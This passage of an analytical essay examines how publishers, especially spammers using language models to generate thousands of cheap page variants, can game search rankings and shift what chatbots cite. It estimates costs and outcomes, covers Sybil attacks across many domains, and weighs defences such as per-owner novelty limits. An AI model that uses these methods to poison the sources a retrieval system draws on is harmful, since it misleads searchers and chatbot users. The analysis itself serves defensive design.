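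The model allows each publisher only one page, but a publisher with several pages can shift the chatbot's answer much further. Suppose half of the answer comes from the average of ten pages. A publisher who owns one of them shifts the answer by a twentieth of the distance he moves his page. If he owns all ten and moves them together, he shifts it by half that distance, and the chatbot then cites his pages as support.

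### A publisher with a thousand pages

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018), an earlier study of the same kind of game, also gives each author one document, as did the student contests. Reinman and colleagues consider only honest revisions that do not lower a page's quality. A spammer with a language model, however, can post a thousand variants for about $17.

A novelty rule works well when a spammer's pages are near-copies of one another, but he can tell the model to make each one different. Suppose he publishes a thousand pages and nine honest publishers have one page each. If his pages are as good on average as theirs and luck determines the order, one of his ranks first 99% of the time without a novelty rule, and an honest page appears in about one top-ten list in 11. Adding the rule changes these results little if his pages cover the subject as widely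 as the honest ones do.

A publisher who posts many pages also learns faster. A student in the contests saw four or five texts ranked per round and needed several rounds to work out what the ranker rewarded. If pages differ along a single scale from 0 to 1, the publisher can find the best position to within 0.001 in one round by posting a thousand evenly spaced variants.

Cheap pages can also fill gaps that publishers of more expensive pages would not find worth filling. Reinman and colleagues proved that under the novelty payoff, some new page would always earn something, whatever the others have published. Suppose the payoff is the share of searches that lead to a visit, and a visit earns half a cent. The third place in the coffee-maker example, with a payoff of 0.029, would cover the cost of a $200 article after about 1.4 million searches and that of a 1.7-cent page after about 120 searches.

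The models describe a page only by how well it fits what searchers want, so they have no penalty for lying, and a publisher can invent a different story for each variant.

The most direct limit is to count novelty per owner, which the engine could do by treating any two pages by one owner as identical, whatever their content. Under maximal marginal relevance with equal weights, a spammer's second page would then score at most 0, even if it were perfectly relevant. An honest page would beat it as long as its relevance score was higher than its similarity to any page above. The spammer would also learn less, because he would see the position of only his best page. However, the rule would also penalize honest publishers with several useful pages on one subject, such as an encyclopedia or a hospital.

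A limit per publisher works only if the engine knows who owns each page, so it invites a Sybil attack, in which one spammer poses as many publishers. He can test his variants on a few sites, then move the ten best to separate domains, which together cost about $100 a year. At $5 in revenue per thousand views, 20,000 views cover that cost. Counting by domain is therefore a weak limit for a single popular query, but evading it becomes expensive if he wants to fill the results for thousands of queries from unrelated domains.

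Publishers can get new domains more easily than new payment details, so an engine could treat sites that share an advertising account, like the 18 that He and Govindan found, as one publisher. An engine could also require a new domain to earn links from trusted sites before its pages can compete, so that a publisher would need more than a registration fee to add another identity.

Slowing the ranking would help against endless revision. If a revised page could change position only once a week, B and C would need more than a year and a half to complete their 86 moves. This limit would help much less against a thousand variants posted on the same day.
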